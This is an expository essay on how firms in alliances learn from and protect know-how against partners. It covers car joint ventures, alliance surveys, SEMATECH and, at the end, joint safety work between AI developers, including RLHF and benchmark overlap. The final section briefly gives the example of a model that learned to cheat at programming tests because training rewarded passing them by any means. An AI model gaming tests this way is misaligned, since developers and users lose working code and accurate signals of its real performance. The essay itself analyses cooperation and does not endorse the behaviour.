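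Chinese firms could have made that improvement without learning from their partners, by hiring better engineers, buying better parts or copying foreign cars that anyone could buy. Bai and colleagues therefore looked at what each firm became good at. BMW, whose cars had strong engines, had a venture with the Chinese firm Brilliance. Toyota, whose cars used little fuel, had one with First Auto Works (FAW). If the Chinese partners learned from these ventures, Brilliance's own models should have had relatively good engines, and FAW's should have been relatively fuel-efficient.

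The pattern was present but modest. When a venture's model was one standard deviation better on some aspect of quality, its Chinese partner's own models were about 0.1 standard deviations better on the same aspect than those of other domestic firms. (A standard deviation measures how much the models typically differ.) This resemblance was about 17 per cent as strong as that between two models made by the same joint venture.

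To check whether Chinese firms had chosen partners with strengths like their own, Bai and colleagues looked separately at ventures from the 1980s and 1990s, when most Chinese carmakers knew too little about passenger cars to have particular strengths. They still found the resemblance. It also developed gradually, as one would expect if the firms were learning. Few patents were transferred, so the partners' knowledge must mostly have spread in other ways.

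Two likely routes were workers who changed jobs and suppliers that served both firms. Workers who changed jobs also helped Chinese carmakers with no tie to the venture, though not as much. Nypro's managers had feared something similar, that people who had learned its methods would take them to competitors.

Altogether, Bai and colleagues estimated that knowledge gained through these ownership ties accounted for 8.3 per cent of the improvement in the Chinese partners' own models, relative to those of domestic firms without a foreign partner. The estimate excludes anything the whole industry learned from having foreign carmakers in the country, so foreign firms may have improved Chinese quality by much more in total. But it suggests that being a partner added less than one might expect, given decades of contact and a government that wanted the technology.

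These ventures are good evidence that partners learn, but not that they race. The foreign firms had come mainly to sell cars and could not leave their partners without giving up production in China. The Chinese firms earned money from the ventures and had no reason to hurry either. Since China lifted the ownership cap in 2022, foreign carmakers have been able to operate without a partner, so the ventures that remain should be better evidence of whether the firms want to stay together.

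### How common are learning races?

Pure learning races seem to be uncommon. In the patent data, the partners' technologies became more alike in about a quarter of alliances, and that group must include partners that were glad to teach each other. The true share could still be higher, because patents miss much know-how and the fear of a race can keep partners from learning enough for anyone to notice. But the Japanese ventures, which many people expected to be the clearest examples, mostly did not end the way a learning race would.

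Partners learn unequal amounts much more often than they race. Unequal learning can shift bargaining power or market share even when neither partner is trying to finish first, and it may harm the partner that learns less as much as a race would.

Races are most likely where the partners have different skills but sell to the same customers, and where neither owns a share of a joint business worth keeping. A firm must also be able to learn its partner's skill and use it alone before the alliance ends. A method for designing a chip or screening a drug probably meets this condition more often than a way of running a car plant.

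## Does trust between individuals protect know-how?

When engineers from two firms work side by side, some will become friends and tell each other things, which a cautious manager might see as a danger. Kale and colleagues argued that these friendships help a firm learn and also make its partner less likely to steal its know-how, so the firm need not choose between learning and protecting itself.

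### What relational capital is

Relational capital is the mutual trust, respect and friendship between the individuals who work across an alliance. It grows from close personal contact, so two firms can share a building for years and still have little of it. They may also lose it when the people who know each other change jobs.

A firm may also expect its partner to behave well because the partner fears sanctions. Gulati called this deterrence-based trust and distinguished it from the trust that grows as firms get to know each other. A manager relying on relational capital thinks "I know these people, and they wouldn't do that" rather than "they wouldn't dare." The difference matters most when the partner can cheat without getting caught, because fear of sanctions then has no effect but friendship still might.

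Shared ownership can restrain two firms even when their managers dislike each other, because each firm has put money into the joint business and would lose some of it if the business failed. Economists call this a mutual hostage situation.

Researchers have often used earlier alliances between the same firms as a proxy for trust because alliances are easy to count. But a firm may return to a partner it distrusts if no one else makes the part it needs. *How managers can build trust in strategic alliances*, a meta-analysis of 64 studies, found that prior ties were a comparatively weak source of trust.

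### How friendship could help with both

An engineer new to a partner's factory can see from the organization chart who runs the moulding department, but not which technician everyone asks for help when a machine malfunctions. Engineers learn this by getting to know the people there. A friend is also likely to be more patient with someone who is slow to pick up a skill. Kale and colleagues expected that without relational capital, the information partners gave each other would be less accurate, less complete and often late.

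Partners usually have some understanding, written or not, about what is off limits. An engineer who breaks it by copying a friend's process also betrays the friend. Kale and colleagues argued that people who trust each other are less inclined to break such an understanding, even when they have the chance.

Trust between individuals protects know-how only if those individuals have some say in how their firm uses it. If a senior executive who has never met the partner decides to build a rival product, the engineers' loyalty may do little to prevent it. Kale and colleagues therefore asked about trust and friendship "at multiple levels" of the two firms.

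They also thought that how partners handle disagreements would matter. In integrative conflict management, the partners solve problems jointly and look for an outcome that suits both, instead of using threats or pressure. Suppose visiting engineers keep asking about a process that the alliance does not cover. The host could ban them from the factory, or managers from both firms could meet, find out why the visitors want the information, and agree on what they may see.

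At the meeting, the visitors learn where the limit is and that the host has noticed their questions. The meeting could therefore protect the host even if the people there don't like each other. But it also gives the host's staff another chance to say too much. Kale and colleagues acknowledged that such frequent and open communication could make it harder for a firm to control what gets out.

### The survey

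To test these ideas, Kale and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 592 US-based companies with annual sales above $50 million, in industries where alliances were common, such as pharmaceuticals, computers and telecommunications. An executive at each company chose one alliance and passed the questionnaire to a manager directly involved in it, who was sometimes the executive. The researchers received 278 replies, of which 212 were complete.

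The managers rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Five were about relational capital: close interaction, respect, trust, friendship and reciprocity between the partners. Three were about whether the company had learned from its partner, and two were about whether it had protected its core skills, or "crown jewels".

Managers who reported more learning also tended to report better protection (a correlation of 0.39). If firms had to give up protection to learn, the correlation should have been negative.

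Kale and colleagues then used regressions, which estimate how closely two things are related when other factors stay the same. Relational capital was associated with both learning (coefficient 0.50) and protection (0.33). Shared ownership and earlier alliances had no clear link with either, which surprised the researchers because previous work had emphasized them heavily.

These results support both parts of the claim. But the researchers also estimated a structural model, which handles several relationships at once. It allowed conflict management to affect learning and protection directly, and also indirectly by building relational capital. The main estimates were:

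| Link | Estimate | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Relational capital to learning | 0.607 | below 0.001 |
| Conflict management to learning | 0.290 | 0.009 |
| Relational capital to protection | 0.130 | 0.131 |
| Conflict management to protection | 0.332 | 0.020 |
| Conflict management to relational capital | 0.519 | 0.001 |

The *p*-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the one observed if there were no real link. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. It is below 0.05 for the link between conflict management and protection, but not for the link between relational capital and protection.

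### What is left of the claim?

We can estimate the indirect effect of conflict management, through friendships, by multiplying the estimates for the two links. For learning, the indirect effect is 0.519 × 0.607, or about 0.32, slightly more than the direct effect of 0.29. For protection, it is 0.519 × 0.130, or about 0.07, compared with a direct effect of 0.33. So if the model is right, handling conflict well helps a firm learn largely because it builds friendships, but it protects the firm mostly in other ways.

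Kale and colleagues thought relational capital might have lost its clear link to protection because the structural model also let conflict management build relational capital. This cannot fully explain the change, because their regressions had already held conflict management constant. More likely, relational capital and conflict management were so closely correlated (0.67) that their effects were hard to separate, so a small change of method could shift the estimated effect from one to the other.

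In the paper, conflict management correlates more strongly with protection (0.56) than relational capital does (0.45). A regression based on these correlations alone would give coefficients of about 0.47 for conflict management and 0.14 for relational capital. These coefficients are much closer to the structural model than to the regressions that Kale and colleagues reported.

Friendship may still protect know-how despite the weak result. Allowing for chance, the true link in the structural model could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.04 to 0.30. For conflict management, the range is about 0.05 to 0.61. The ranges overlap a good deal, so the study does not establish that conflict management protects know-how better than friendship does.

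It is also unclear which part of conflict management protects a firm. Of the six statements that measured it, one was about having an explicit mechanism for resolving conflicts and another was about closely monitoring contact between the two firms' managers. A manager could agree strongly with both and hardly trust the partner, so some of the protection may have come from the monitoring.

### Would a manager know?

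The same manager rated the friendship, the learning and the protection of know-how in each alliance. A manager who is pleased with an alliance will probably rate all three highly, which would make the ratings correlate even if none of the three affected the others.

A manager may also be wrong about how well the firm's know-how is protected. If a partner quietly takes know-how and the manager likes the partner too much to suspect this, the manager will report both a good friendship and good protection.

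Some evidence suggests that friendship makes people less observant. *Trust But Verify*, an article on research into start-ups and their alliance partners, describes entrepreneurs who grew so close to a partner that they stopped complaining about delays and poor quality. They let the partner make decisions for them and no longer noticed signs of incompetence. About half of the start-ups in such alliances recovered, after an imminent threat forced the entrepreneur to face the problem. These entrepreneurs overlooked bad work rather than theft, but theft is usually harder to see.

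Trust might also result from protection instead of causing it. A firm that has worked with a partner for three years and lost nothing has good reason to trust it. Kale and colleagues tested a model in which relational capital improved conflict management, instead of the other way round, and it fitted the data less well. They did not test one in which protection led to trust, though they acknowledged that it could. Because their answers came from a single point in time, they could not tell which came first.

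Kale and colleagues heard from only one partner in each alliance, which makes the positive correlation between learning and protection harder to interpret. A firm that won a learning race would also report learning a lot and keeping its own skills safe, while its partner might have reported the opposite. Friendship could even have helped the winner by making the other firm's engineers more willing to explain things. The researchers recognized that one partner may learn more than the other and that their data could not show this.

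Surveying both partners at the start of the alliance and again a few years later would deal with most of these problems. If friendship protects know-how, both firms in a friendly alliance should report that they kept to themselves the know-how they didn't want to share.

### Friends who talk too much

Trust can only prevent deliberate cheating, but Minbaeva and Tsang argue in *Unintentional, unavoidable, and beneficial knowledge leakage* that leakage is often unintentional. An engineer may mention a supplier's name over dinner without meaning to give anything away. Friends have more of these conversations, so friendship could reduce theft while increasing accidental leaks.

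Kale and colleagues have a partial reply. If friendship mainly led to leaks, relational capital should have been associated with worse protection, and it was not in any of their analyses. Reported protection was not clearly worse in older alliances either, although secrets had had more time to get out. But the two effects may have roughly cancelled out, which would also explain why the direct link was so weak.

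Whether trust protects know-how may depend on whether the partners compete. *Partner trustworthiness, knowledge flow in strategic alliances, and firm competitiveness* (2016) reports a survey of 205 firms. When the partners did not compete, firms with more trustworthy partners leaked less knowledge. When they did compete, leakage fell as trustworthiness increased, but beyond a certain point leakage rose again. Firms learned more from trustworthy partners in both kinds of alliance.

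One plausible explanation is that a firm stops guarding its knowledge when it trusts its partner completely. This may do little harm if the partner makes different products, because it will have no use for most of what it learns, but a competitor can use much more. If the U-shape is real, friendship is least reliable as protection in alliances between competitors, where a learning race would do the most damage.

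### Open communication between competitors

*Formalization, communication quality, and opportunistic behavior in R&D alliances between competitors* (Walter, Walter and Müller, 2015) studies 82 alliances between young German technology companies and established firms that were actual or potential competitors. The young companies averaged 23 employees and were about three and a half years old. A company that small could go out of business if it lost its main technology to a partner.

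One case in the paper is Sendo, which worked with Microsoft on the first phone to use a mobile version of Windows. Sendo later sued Microsoft, accusing it of stealing key technology and passing it to HTC, a manufacturer that could make the phone cheaply.

Walter and colleagues asked young companies how much critical knowledge of technology, production, marketing and management each had lost to its partner. Companies reported smaller losses when the partners exchanged useful information promptly and honestly, even after the researchers controlled for how much the company trusted its partner. The researchers concluded that managers could communicate openly and still keep some "healthy distrust".

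Companies also reported larger losses when the alliance had more written rules and procedures. The rules may have annoyed the partner into behaving worse, made losses easier to detect, or made the company suspicious of innocent behaviour. Walter and colleagues could not tell which. More surprisingly, losses were larger when one partner owned shares in the other, perhaps because an owner can learn a lot by attending board meetings.

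The researchers questioned two people at each company, a senior manager and someone who worked on the alliance directly. This improved on Kale and colleagues' survey, but it did not make the result on communication more reliable, because the person closer to the work rated both the communication and the losses. Someone who felt cheated would probably have rated the partner's honesty low too.

Walter and colleagues had also suspected that a good relationship might make small thefts easier to excuse. They drew on 2013 research by Jap and colleagues, which found that people who got on well were more inclined to take advantage of each other when little was at stake. Such people could tell themselves that the other person wouldn't mind or probably knew already. An engineer might reason this way about borrowing a friend's technique, especially if the friend had borrowed some before.

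Walter and colleagues therefore expected good communication to protect less against the loss of knowledge than against a more serious kind of opportunism, in which one partner manipulates the other's strategy for its own gain. They found no significant difference between the two effects. However, good communication did weaken the link between written rules and manipulation, but not the link between written rules and lost knowledge.

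### What larger reviews add

Later studies generally support the idea that trust helps firms learn. Liu, Ghauri and Sinkovics, in *Understanding the impact of relational capital and organizational learning on alliance outcomes*, found that trust and interaction gave partners a basis for acquiring each other's knowledge. A survey of new British technology firms, *Knowledge acquisition and leakage in inter‐firm relationships involving new technology‐based firms*, found that firms relying more on relationships to govern their joint projects acquired more knowledge.

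Trust also seems to make alliances more successful. The meta-analysis of 64 studies found a strong link between trust and alliance performance. *Calculative trust, relational trust, and organizational performance* (Bai, Su and Xin, 2024) combined 60 studies and found that performance was better both with trust based on calculation and with trust based on the relationship. But an alliance can perform well while one partner loses its know-how.

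More trust is not always better, even for performance. Rekha Krishnan and colleagues in the Netherlands studied 126 alliances between Indian and foreign firms. In SFU Business' *When Does Trust Matter to Alliance Performance?*, she called trust "a double-edged sword". Its effect on performance depended on whether the partners were mainly unsure about each other's behaviour or about changes outside their control, such as a shift in technology.

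The kind of trust may also matter. *Competence- and Integrity-Based Trust in Interorganizational Relationships* (Connelly, Crook and colleagues, 2018) separates trust in a partner's competence from trust in its honesty. A supplier may deliver perfect parts on time and still lie about its costs. The meta-analysis combined 150 samples covering more than 37,000 relationships between organizations. Trust in a partner's honesty reduced the costs of managing a relationship about ten times as effectively as trust in its competence did.

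Those costs include monitoring the partner and haggling over changes, but not lost know-how. Firms that trust a partner's honesty save money partly because they monitor that partner less. If the protection in Kale and colleagues' survey came partly from monitoring, a firm that grows more trusting may lose some of that protection.

Connelly and colleagues also explain why a partner might try to keep this kind of trust. People readily forgive one piece of bad work, because even a competent firm can make a mistake. But they tend to treat one dishonest act as proof of a dishonest character. A partner caught stealing a process may therefore lose the whole relationship. This incentive is strongest where the firm can detect theft, because a partner that isn't caught loses nothing.

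### An experiment with alliances

Surveys cannot easily separate the effect of good communication from the effect of being in an alliance that is going well. Agarwal, Croson and Mahoney (2010), in *The Role of Incentives and Communication in Strategic Alliances*, avoided this problem by creating alliances in a laboratory and randomly choosing which ones could communicate.

The 405 participants were business students, most of them with several years of work experience. Each played the manager of a firm in a five-firm alliance, and the researchers paid them in cash according to how well they did. The alliance's common pool began with 100 units of resources. In every period, each firm received 20 more units and decided how many to give to the pool or take from it.

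Each unit a firm kept was worth $1,000 in the game's currency, which represented a private benefit. If the pool reached 150 units, every firm also received a bonus, which represented the common benefits. The pool then shrank by a third, so a successful alliance started the next period with 100 units again. The game had an 80 per cent chance of continuing after each period, and it lasted 11 periods.

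Some alliances had high bonuses of $35,000 or $40,000 per firm. If all five firms gave ten units, a firm with the smaller bonus earned $45,000, which included $10,000 for the units it kept. If nobody gave anything, it earned $20,000. But if it gave ten units and the others gave none, it earned only $10,000. Cooperating was therefore the best choice only for a firm that expected the others to cooperate.

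In other alliances the bonuses were only $4,000 or $5,000, so it made no sense to give up units worth $50,000 in total to earn them. In mixed alliances, three firms had high bonuses and two had low ones. These alliances could still succeed if the three firms with high bonuses gave most of the units and the other two did not take units from the pool.

Some of the alliances with high or mixed bonuses could use a chat box, in which participants could write to the whole group or privately to one other firm. The percentages show how often the pool reached 150 units:

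| Bonuses | Without communication | With communication |
|---|---|---|
| Low for all firms | 0% | Not tested |
| High for all firms | 27% | 59% |
| High for three firms, low for two | 10% | 22% |

Incentives clearly mattered, since no alliance with low bonuses succeeded. This fits Khanna and colleagues' model. But high bonuses were not enough. Without communication, the alliances failed almost three-quarters of the time, although everyone would have earned more by cooperating.

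Communication roughly doubled the success rate. Without it, alliances that started badly seldom recovered, while those that could communicate tended to improve from one period to the next. The messages suggest why. In one group, a participant pointed out that they would always reach the target if everyone gave ten units each time. Another participant entered the wrong number, apologized, and promised to put in 15 units "to win back your trust". Without the chat box, the others might have taken the mistake for greed and stopped contributing.

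Agarwal and colleagues concluded that incentives and communication work best together. Their experiment supports this only in part, because they did not test communication with low bonuses. Economists would expect promises to achieve little with bonuses that low, since a firm would still earn more by breaking them. Even with high bonuses and communication, the alliances fell short of the target about 40 per cent of the time.

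Because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, we can be fairly confident that communication caused the improvement. The participants were anonymous, so a few typed messages helped even without friendship. This is good evidence that communication makes it easier for partners to cooperate, but much weaker evidence that it lets them protect know-how, because the game contained none. When someone took a unit from the pool, it was gone and everyone could see that the pool was smaller. When a partner learns a firm's process, the firm still has the process and may not notice that the partner has learned it.

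Agarwal and colleagues compare their results with the alliance between Ford and Mazda, drawing on a 1992 *BusinessWeek* article. By then the two carmakers had worked together for 13 years. They approved joint projects one at a time, mainly on the condition that each one benefited both companies. Mazda's president, Yoshihiro Wada, thought it was most important for people to meet face to face and talk freely. But the companies also had four senior people monitoring the alliance. One of them, the Mazda board member David Gunderson, said that "the concern is always there that one party will benefit unfairly".

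## How do firms limit what a partner can learn?

Before the joint work starts, a firm can limit what its partner learns by deciding which activities to share, how to divide them, who may speak to the partner and when to hand over each piece of knowledge.

No such choice will hide everything. *The Scope and Governance of International R&D Alliances* (Oxley and Sampson, 2004) lists what a firm may learn about its partner in a research alliance: hints about the direction of the partner's research, figures to compare with its own performance, the names of good people to hire, formulas and designs, and practical know-how. Oxley and Sampson thought the hints, figures and names would leak from any research alliance, at least where they concerned the joint work. Firms have more control over their designs and know-how.

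### Narrow scope

The simplest precaution is to do less together. Oxley and Sampson studied 208 research and development alliances in electronics and telecommunications equipment, nearly all from 1996. In 63 per cent of them, the partners did only research and development together. In the rest, they also manufactured or marketed products jointly, which exposes more know-how because staff who run a factory together see each other's routines.

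Oxley and Sampson expected direct competitors to keep to research. They had no direct measure of competition, so they looked at whether the partners had their main business in the same industry and their headquarters in the same country. The averages in the paper imply these percentages:

| Partners | Went beyond research | Manufactured jointly | Marketed jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same industry (28 alliances) | 29% | 29% | 11% |
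| Different industries (180) | 38% | 18% | 31% |
| Same country (121) | 29% | 17% | 23% |
| Different countries (87) | 48% | 22% | 34% |

Partners from the same country were clearly less likely to go beyond research. Partners in the same industry mainly avoided joint marketing, which could have shown a competitor their customers and prices, but they were no more reluctant than other firms to manufacture together. Joint manufacturing depended more on whether the partners held patents in similar fields, probably because they needed to understand each other's technology. An alliance can therefore be narrow because the partners are unable to do more together, rather than because they are afraid to.

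Leading firms were more cautious. Of the alliances with at least one partner on a magazine's list of the top 100 technology companies, 27 per cent went beyond research, compared with 44 per cent of the others. Firms that are behind have less to lose and may need to work closely together to catch up.

Competitors might also have avoided joint marketing for fear of antitrust action. Oxley and Sampson doubt this, partly because American law became more lenient towards joint research in 1984 and joint production in 1993. But they mention no similar change for joint marketing, where competitors held back most.

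A firm can also protect itself through an equity joint venture, because shared ownership gives its partner less reason to steal. Oxley and Sampson found that partners who manufactured jointly were more likely to form an equity joint venture, and vice versa. They concluded that narrow scope and shared ownership can substitute for each other. However, a joint factory needs an owner, so joint manufacturing and joint ventures might go together even if no firm feared a leak. Oxley and Sampson found no such link for joint marketing, which firms seem to have avoided when they foresaw trouble.

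The study is good evidence that competitors choose narrower alliances, but it did not measure whether doing so reduced the know-how they lost. Narrower alliances probably also had a drawback, since research on product development suggests that firms often get better products to market sooner when researchers, factory engineers and sales staff work together from the start. Partners who share only the research may find out late that their design is hard to manufacture.

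### When does narrowing backfire?

In Khanna and colleagues' model, a narrower alliance can be more dangerous because the partner can use what it learns for its own benefit in more markets outside the alliance. In the earlier example, cutting the alliance from eight of firm A's markets to four would raise A's private benefits from 60 to 80 and lower its common benefits from 40 to 20, if A still learned as much.

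The narrower alliance would reduce A's private benefits only if it cut A's learning by more than a quarter. If A learned half as much, its private benefits would fall to 40 and its common benefits to 10. Firm B would lose less know-how, but A would have less reason to stay in the alliance.

A firm that wants to protect its know-how should usually limit the alliance's activities rather than its markets. Keeping an activity such as manufacturing out of the alliance can hide a great deal from the partner, and the partners may still sell the resulting product in just as many markets. They need the same know-how to serve whichever markets remain, so dropping a market usually hides little.

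Narrowing the alliance also makes more sense when the partner is a direct competitor, because covering more markets does little to restrain a direct competitor. A wide alliance protects know-how better when the project requires showing it to the partner, and when the partner would mostly use it in unrelated businesses. These are predictions from theory. When Oxley and Sampson wrote, nobody had measured alliance scope as Khanna and colleagues define it.

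### Dividing the work

Partners can also divide a research project into separate tasks. Each firm develops its own part, and they discuss only the interface, meaning what each part must do to work with the other. One alliance in Oxley and Sampson's data adapted 3M's tape cartridges for IBM's tape products. A project like this should be easy to divide, because IBM needs to know the cartridge's size and how it performs, but not how 3M makes it.

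A project is harder to divide when the technology is new. Hewlett-Packard and IBM, for example, planned to develop and manufacture advanced fibre-optic components together. At the start of such a project, engineers may not know which part should solve which problem. If they fix the interface too early, they may have to redesign both parts later, and neither team will know enough about the other's work to suggest a better solution.

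Oxley and Sampson cite earlier research suggesting that partners who collaborate only on research can often divide the work so that they reveal little know-how, and can use contracts to protect their designs. They could not test this because public announcements of alliances seldom describe how the partners divide the work.

Dividing the work gives each firm access to its partner's skill but makes that skill hard to internalize. This may matter little if the partners only want a product, but it defeats much of the purpose of an alliance they formed to learn from each other.

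### Gatekeepers

A firm can limit what a partner learns by appointing a gatekeeper, a named employee who handles all of the partner's requests. The gatekeeper can refuse a request, and may notice when several individually harmless requests would together reveal something valuable. In Hamel's study, the American company that lost track of what it had told its European partner had no gatekeeper.

A gatekeeper works better for documents and factory visits than for know-how. Engineers who work side by side will not send every question through a third person, and requiring them to would slow the joint work.

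A gatekeeper can also be someone who brings outside knowledge into a project. Katz and Tushman (1980) compared projects with and without such a gatekeeper in a single research and development organization. The gatekeepers helped on "locally oriented" tasks, where the problems and vocabulary are particular to the organization. On tasks that specialists anywhere would understand, direct communication between project members and outsiders worked best. If the same is true in alliances, sending everything through one person will do the most harm in basic research, where scientists from the two firms could easily understand each other.

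Neither example shows how much know-how a gatekeeper protects. Kapmeier's simulations don't either, because they assume perfect gatekeepers, who keep knowledge inside the project without slowing the joint research. Real gatekeepers would probably find that difficult.

### Staged disclosure

Firms that are wary of each other can exchange knowledge a piece at a time, each waiting for the other to contribute before giving more. If one firm stops, the other has given away only the latest piece without return. But a firm that has received everything it wanted has no reason to make its own last contribution, and its partner may foresee this and stop sooner. The exchange is therefore more likely to work if the partners will still need each other after it ends.

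Motorola and Toshiba used a version of this in their late-1980s venture. According to the National Academies' *Case Studies of U.S.-Japan Technology Linkages in Semiconductors*, Motorola had tried for more than 20 years to sell more semiconductors in Japan. Toshiba was behind its Japanese competitors NEC and Fujitsu in microprocessors. The two firms agreed on a formula that tied each release of know-how to Motorola's share of the Japanese market.

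Motorola began with an 8-bit microprocessor. In 1988 Toshiba started making Motorola's more advanced 32-bit 68020, probably because Motorola had reached one of its sales goals.

An advantage of the formula was that both firms could check market share. It also helped that Motorola was handing over circuit designs and software code, which are fairly easy to release in stages. Toshiba's skill in manufacturing memory chips was harder to ration, because the partners built and ran a factory together. Motorola could use what it learned there in its other factories.

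Motorola's sales in Japan rose markedly. In 1990 the partners announced they would jointly develop a microprocessor for a Toyota engine, which suggests they had come to trust each other. Toshiba gained less from the microprocessor know-how, at least at first, partly because most personal computer makers preferred Intel's chips. Sharing the know-how in stages protected Motorola if Toshiba failed to help, but Toshiba still bore the risk that the know-how would be worth little. Toshiba also had to wait for newer designs, in an industry where old ones quickly lose value.

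This is only one case, and the firms kept many details confidential. Motorola had also chosen its partner carefully after earlier failures in Japan, including a licensing deal with Hitachi that ended in lawsuits, so the alliance might have gone well without the formula.

### SEMATECH changes its agenda

Competitors can also choose a joint project that reveals less of what they most want to protect. The members of SEMATECH did this when they dropped their plan to develop a production process together.

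Fourteen American semiconductor manufacturers formed the SEMATECH consortium in 1987 and 1988, as they were losing ground to Japan. Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, put its planned budget at $200 million a year, half of it from the Defense Department. Making a chip took more than 100 steps, so each member had a lot of process know-how to protect.

SEMATECH's members therefore held back. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that they would not commit their best engineers and spent far more on developing their own processes than SEMATECH did. In its second year, SEMATECH turned to projects with equipment and materials suppliers. *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) attributes this shift mainly to the members' reluctance to share.

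SEMATECH's members might have wanted to help their suppliers even if they had trusted each other completely. SEMATECH could not easily imitate high-volume production, because its charter did not allow it to make commercial products. American equipment suppliers were also in trouble. In 1980 the world's nine largest were all American, but by 1990 four of the top five were Japanese.

Rivalry was weaker on the new agenda because all the members bought equipment. A more reliable machine would help each of them, and each could still keep secret how it used the machine.

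But the suppliers also competed with each other and now worried that their secrets would leak through SEMATECH. So the consortium moved most equipment projects from its common facility to the suppliers' sites and generally let the suppliers own any resulting intellectual property. Selete, a later Japanese consortium, tested most machines in a central laboratory and put up temporary barriers between similar ones.

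SEMATECH kept its new agenda after government funding ended in 1996, and its members contributed more than before. By then they were also willing to work with some foreign competitors, although SEMATECH had turned away NEC in 1988. A project that began in 1995 brought together 13 chip makers from the United States, Europe, South Korea and Taiwan to prepare for larger silicon wafers. Intel and IBM had each led an earlier change of wafer size and found that leading cost them more than it was worth.

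The chip makers agreed on common standards before they changed wafer size. They had used ten systems to carry wafers of the old size, but would accept only two for the new one. A standard of this kind is an interface, so companies can agree on it without revealing how they make their chips.

The drawback of the safer agenda was its short time horizon. *Collaborative R&D*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites SEMATECH as an example of a consortium that looks only three to five years ahead. The consortium spent much of its effort on performance standards for new equipment, which help firms adopt technology more than create it. A research-grant summary on Grantome describes SEMATECH as successful in some ways but not a model for long-term research among competitors.

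Firms also find it hard to keep outsiders from benefiting from such work. Flamm and Wang describe a study by John Horrigan of how share prices responded to SEMATECH's technical announcements. The announcements helped members such as IBM, which used chips in their own computers, but made little difference to members such as Intel that mainly sold chips. There was some evidence that companies outside the consortium also gained, which makes sense if competitors could buy the same improved machines.

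## What could a rival AI developer learn from joint safety work?

SEMATECH's members found joint projects that revealed little about how each made chips. Rival AI developers could do the same where making models safer requires different knowledge from making them more capable. This is true of some safety work, but one of the most successful safety techniques so far also helped turn language models into products people wanted to use.

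### Five ways to cooperate

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists ways for frontier developers to work together directly. They could test each other's models, report incidents to each other, exchange methods for alignment (making a model act as its developer intends), pool computing power, or jointly build models for safety tests. The paper also lists common standards and agreed pauses in development, which need less contact between the companies' engineers.

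Felstead writes about antitrust law and does not rate how much information each form of joint work would leak. The ratings below are estimates based on what each kind of work involves.

| Form | What the partner sees | Kind of knowledge | How soon it could use it | Help in building stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a released model | Answers much like those any customer can get | Information | Days | Little beyond ordinary access |
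| Testing an unreleased model | What the model can do before its launch | Information | Days to weeks | Moderate |
| Sharing incidents | What went wrong and how the developer fixed it | Mostly information | Days to weeks | Usually low, but higher if the cause lay in training |
| Exchanging alignment methods | Training recipes, data and failed attempts | Both | Weeks to months | Anywhere from none to high |
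| Pooling computing power | The size and timing of jobs, and perhaps the software that runs them | Information, plus know-how if engineers work together | Months | Low for hardware alone |
| Building models jointly | Data, code and everyday decisions about training | Mostly know-how | The next training run | High |

When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, the models were already public, which Felstead regards as a possible shortcoming. Testing before release could catch a danger before it reaches the public, but Felstead acknowledges that it could also let a competitor infer market-sensitive information. For example, a tester might find that the new model can do a task the tester's own company had thought out of reach. Even without knowing how its rival had managed it, the company could immediately assign researchers to the task.

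An incident report can leave out most details of how a model works, unless the incident's cause lies in the training. Suppose a developer reports that a model learned to cheat at programming because its training rewarded it for passing tests by any means. A rival could correct the same fault in its own training, which would probably make its model better at programming as well as safer.

Felstead suggests that pooled computing power would help smaller developers and protect safety work when resources are short. Lending a partner processors reveals little, but engineers who worked side by side to keep thousands of them running together for weeks would gain know-how that applies directly to training larger models.

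Building models together reveals the most to a rival. Felstead means models used only for safety tests, which could be small. But the two teams would still have to choose data, agree on settings and work out why training runs failed, and they could apply what they learned to any model.

### Training from human feedback

The clearest case of safety work that produced an insight relevant to capabilities began as a joint project between rivals. In 2017, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. Their concern was safety, because people often cannot write down exactly what they want a system to do, and a system that pursues a badly written goal may do something harmful.

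Their solution was to have a person watch two short clips of the system's behaviour and pick the better one. A second model learned to predict these choices, and the system learned to behave in ways this model rated highly. In one demonstration, a simulated robot used about 900 of these choices to learn to do a backflip, without anyone writing a formula for a good one.

OpenAI later used the same approach on its language model GPT-3. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text, which gives it a lot of knowledge but doesn't make it answer questions. If asked to explain something, it might reply with a list of similar requests. Ouyang and colleagues described the remedy in a 2022 paper on the InstructGPT models. Contractors wrote good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked answers the model had produced, and OpenAI trained the model towards the kind they preferred.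 OpenAI wanted the models to follow their users' intentions, tell fewer falsehoods and produce less abusive text.

People who compared the results preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. The tuning, a safety technique, had therefore improved the results for users more than making the model over 100 times larger.

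Tuning made the small model's existing knowledge easier to use, but did not give it more knowledge than the large model. It also slightly worsened performance on some standard tests until the researchers adjusted the method. But ease of use matters to customers, and ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched later in 2022, relied on the same kind of training.

The two laboratories found this insight together and then published it, so neither could have kept it from the other. Its commercial value took about five years to become obvious, so a gatekeeper at either laboratory who checked the paper about backflips for commercially sensitive information in 2017 would probably have approved it.

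### Do safety tests measure capability?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for overlap between safety and capability beyond the single technique of training from human feedback. They combined each model's results on 12 ordinary tests, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, into one capability score. They then checked whether models with higher capability scores also did better on each safety test. A correlation of 1 means that the two scores rank the models in the same order, and −1 means the opposite order.

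| What the safety test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Avoiding popular misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people like | 0.79 |
| Resisting three kinds of "jailbreak", prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other, so the first two safety tests were no more distinct from capability than the capability tests were from each other. Ren and colleagues warned that a developer could build a stronger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety. They also found it hard to predict which tests would overlap with capability.

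*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for newer models. It ran 53 models on 56 tests, 39 of them for safety. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability rankings than with one another. More capable models tended to do worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The findings held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

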